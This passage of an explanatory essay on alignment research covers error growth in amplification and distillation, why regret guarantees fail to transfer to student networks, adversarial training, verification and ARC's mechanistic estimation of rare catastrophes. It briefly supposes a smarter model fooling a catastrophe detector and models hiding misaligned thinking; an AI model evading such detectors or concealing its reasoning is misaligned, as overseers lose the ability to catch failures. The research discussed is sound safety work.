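When g is below 1, later rounds correct earlier failures faster than they spread, and the failure rate levels off at 0.5%/(1 − g). But g can easily be above 1, because the amplified system calls the model many times for each answer, and failures then multiply from round to round. If an answer uses ten calls and one bad call can spoil it, g can be as high as 10, and the failure rate could reach 55.5% in the third round.

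H can reduce g by cross-checking. If three copies each fail on 1% of questions independently, a majority fails on about 0.03%. But the copies share weights, so they will tend to fail on the same questions, much as KataGo's extra visits repeated the same wrong estimate. Correction therefore works best on mistakes that H can recognize, or that show up when H asks the question in another way, and persuasive wrong answers are the most likely to survive.

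A contributor to the Alignment Forum used AlphaGo Zero to make a similar argument. The retrained network copies the search imperfectly, but the next search corrects more than retraining lost. Distillation can therefore do some damage in each round, as long as the next amplification can repair it.

A reader raised the same problem in a discussion of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator that asks for help, objecting that its guarantee covers one round of imitation and that small drifts could accumulate over many. A co-author replied that the bounds should chain together but would grow. Another commenter thought a designer could compensate by making the imitator more cautious from the start.

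### Why a proof about the teacher does not cover the student

Theorists often prove that an idealized learner has low regret, which is the total loss it suffers beyond that of the best policy in some reference class. Developers might hope that a network trained on this learner's choices inherits the guarantee. Suppose the learner's regret over T steps is at most R, and the student disagrees with it in a share ε of the steps on the learner's own runs. If each step costs at most 1, the classical bound by Ross and colleagues limits the student's regret only to

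R + T²ε

With T = 1,000, R = 32 and ε = 0.0001, the guaranteed limit rises from 32 to 132. Foster and colleagues' better bound requires a student that can represent its teacher exactly, and no network can represent a learner that considers every computable hypothesis.

An idealized learner also keeps learning, so it stops making a mistake after a few losses and its regret stays low. A student with fixed weights repeats the mistake whenever the same situation comes up, so its regret can grow for as long as it runs.

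Even a learner that continues to update can fail badly at a particular moment, because a regret bound limits only the total. One standard bound for choosing among d options, with feedback only on the chosen one, is

2√(d · log(d) · T)

For 10 options and a million steps, the regret bound is about 9,600, or just under 1% of the steps. The bound allows those losses to occur all at once. A commenter raised this with Christiano, using the example of a learner whose regret is 1,000 below its bound and which could therefore get its next 1,000 answers wrong. Christiano agreed that guaranteeing one good answer would take 1,001 attempts.

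His plan relies on guarantees about average performance only where those are enough. He would have the amplified system repeatedly search for inputs on which a model behaves badly. If 10% of these tests go wrong, the model may still be safe on every input, because the other tests can find its flaws. This requires that the faulty tests don't all miss the same flaw.

To carry a guarantee from teacher to student, developers need one more statement, which can take either of two forms:

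- The student agrees with the teacher on every input.
- The safety property holds for every policy whose error is at most η, and the student's error is at most η in every situation it will meet.

The ACAS Xu tables are finite, so Boniol and colleagues could establish that their diagrams agreed with them completely. Hertneck and colleagues relied on an error margin, which they checked by sampling. A general assistant has too many possible inputs to list, and nobody knows how large an error it could make and still be safe.

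### Searching for failures and proving their absence

In adversarial training, a person or program looks for inputs on which the model fails, and the model trains on them. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tried this on a classifier that filters out story continuations in which someone gets hurt, using a tool that helped people find the classifier's mistakes. This approach can leave failures that nobody finds. In one of Christiano's examples, finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so the thirtieth alone would take 34 years. The worry is realistic, as the new attacks on KataGo after nine rounds of this kind of training show.

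Verification means searching for a proof that no input produces bad behaviour, which requires an exact description of bad behaviour. Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as that description. Verification could then turn a slow, reliable model into a fast, reliable one, which distillation alone does not guarantee. A critic replied that most verification methods need fast, unlimited access to the description, while consulting this model would take a lot of computation. Christiano thought the extra computation might be modest for a property that is easy to satisfy.

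### Estimating failures from the network's structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on another way to find failures that tests miss. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts with a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. One program searches for the kinds of input most likely to cause a catastrophe, while training adjusts the model to make catastrophes less likely on those inputs. This requires an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and random tests are nearly useless for that when catastrophes are rare.

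Knowing the network's structure can make the probability of a catastrophe easier to estimate. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each has a one-in-a-million probability, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples in total, while observing one catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

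ARC's matching sampling principle conjectures that for every type of network, a suitable explanation of its structure allows an estimate at least as accurate as random sampling in about the same time. The estimate has to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it is made without assuming the network behaves on untested inputs as it does on tested ones. For example, suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an average of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, unless there was also an explanation of why the other outputs should be 1. Similarly, a model's good behaviour in tests would not be enough to conclude that it behaves well on untested inputs.

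ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) does this for simple layered networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) with random weights. The method works out how the input distribution changes from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. Its estimates were off by less than 30% for some events 100 times too rare for sampling to detect reliably.

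The researchers also tried "mechanistic distillation". They trained a student network to match a teacher of a different width by reducing an estimate of the average mismatch over all inputs, instead of the mismatch on samples. The method didn't outperform ordinary training, but the experiment showed that it can work. Even a perfect version would measure an average over some distribution, so a developer would still have to choose that distribution and give rare disasters enough weight.

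The method doesn't yet work on trained networks, because the estimator would need information about their non-random structure. In a June 2026 overview, Michael Winer of ARC describes a plan to watch training and record this structure as it forms, since it might be hard to detect in a finished network. He says the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. The catastrophe detector is another difficulty, because a smarter model could fool it. ARC suggests building the detector from several language models that deliberate together, which would again make safety depend on something like an amplified system.

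Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says its programme depends on two bets, that everything a neural network does has an explanation and that finding these explanations is practical. He thinks the first is very likely but gives the second less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and considers the programme the most promising single backup if existing methods break down. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligent AI under control.

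Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks' mechanisms. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, it now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within 18 months, such as detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down.
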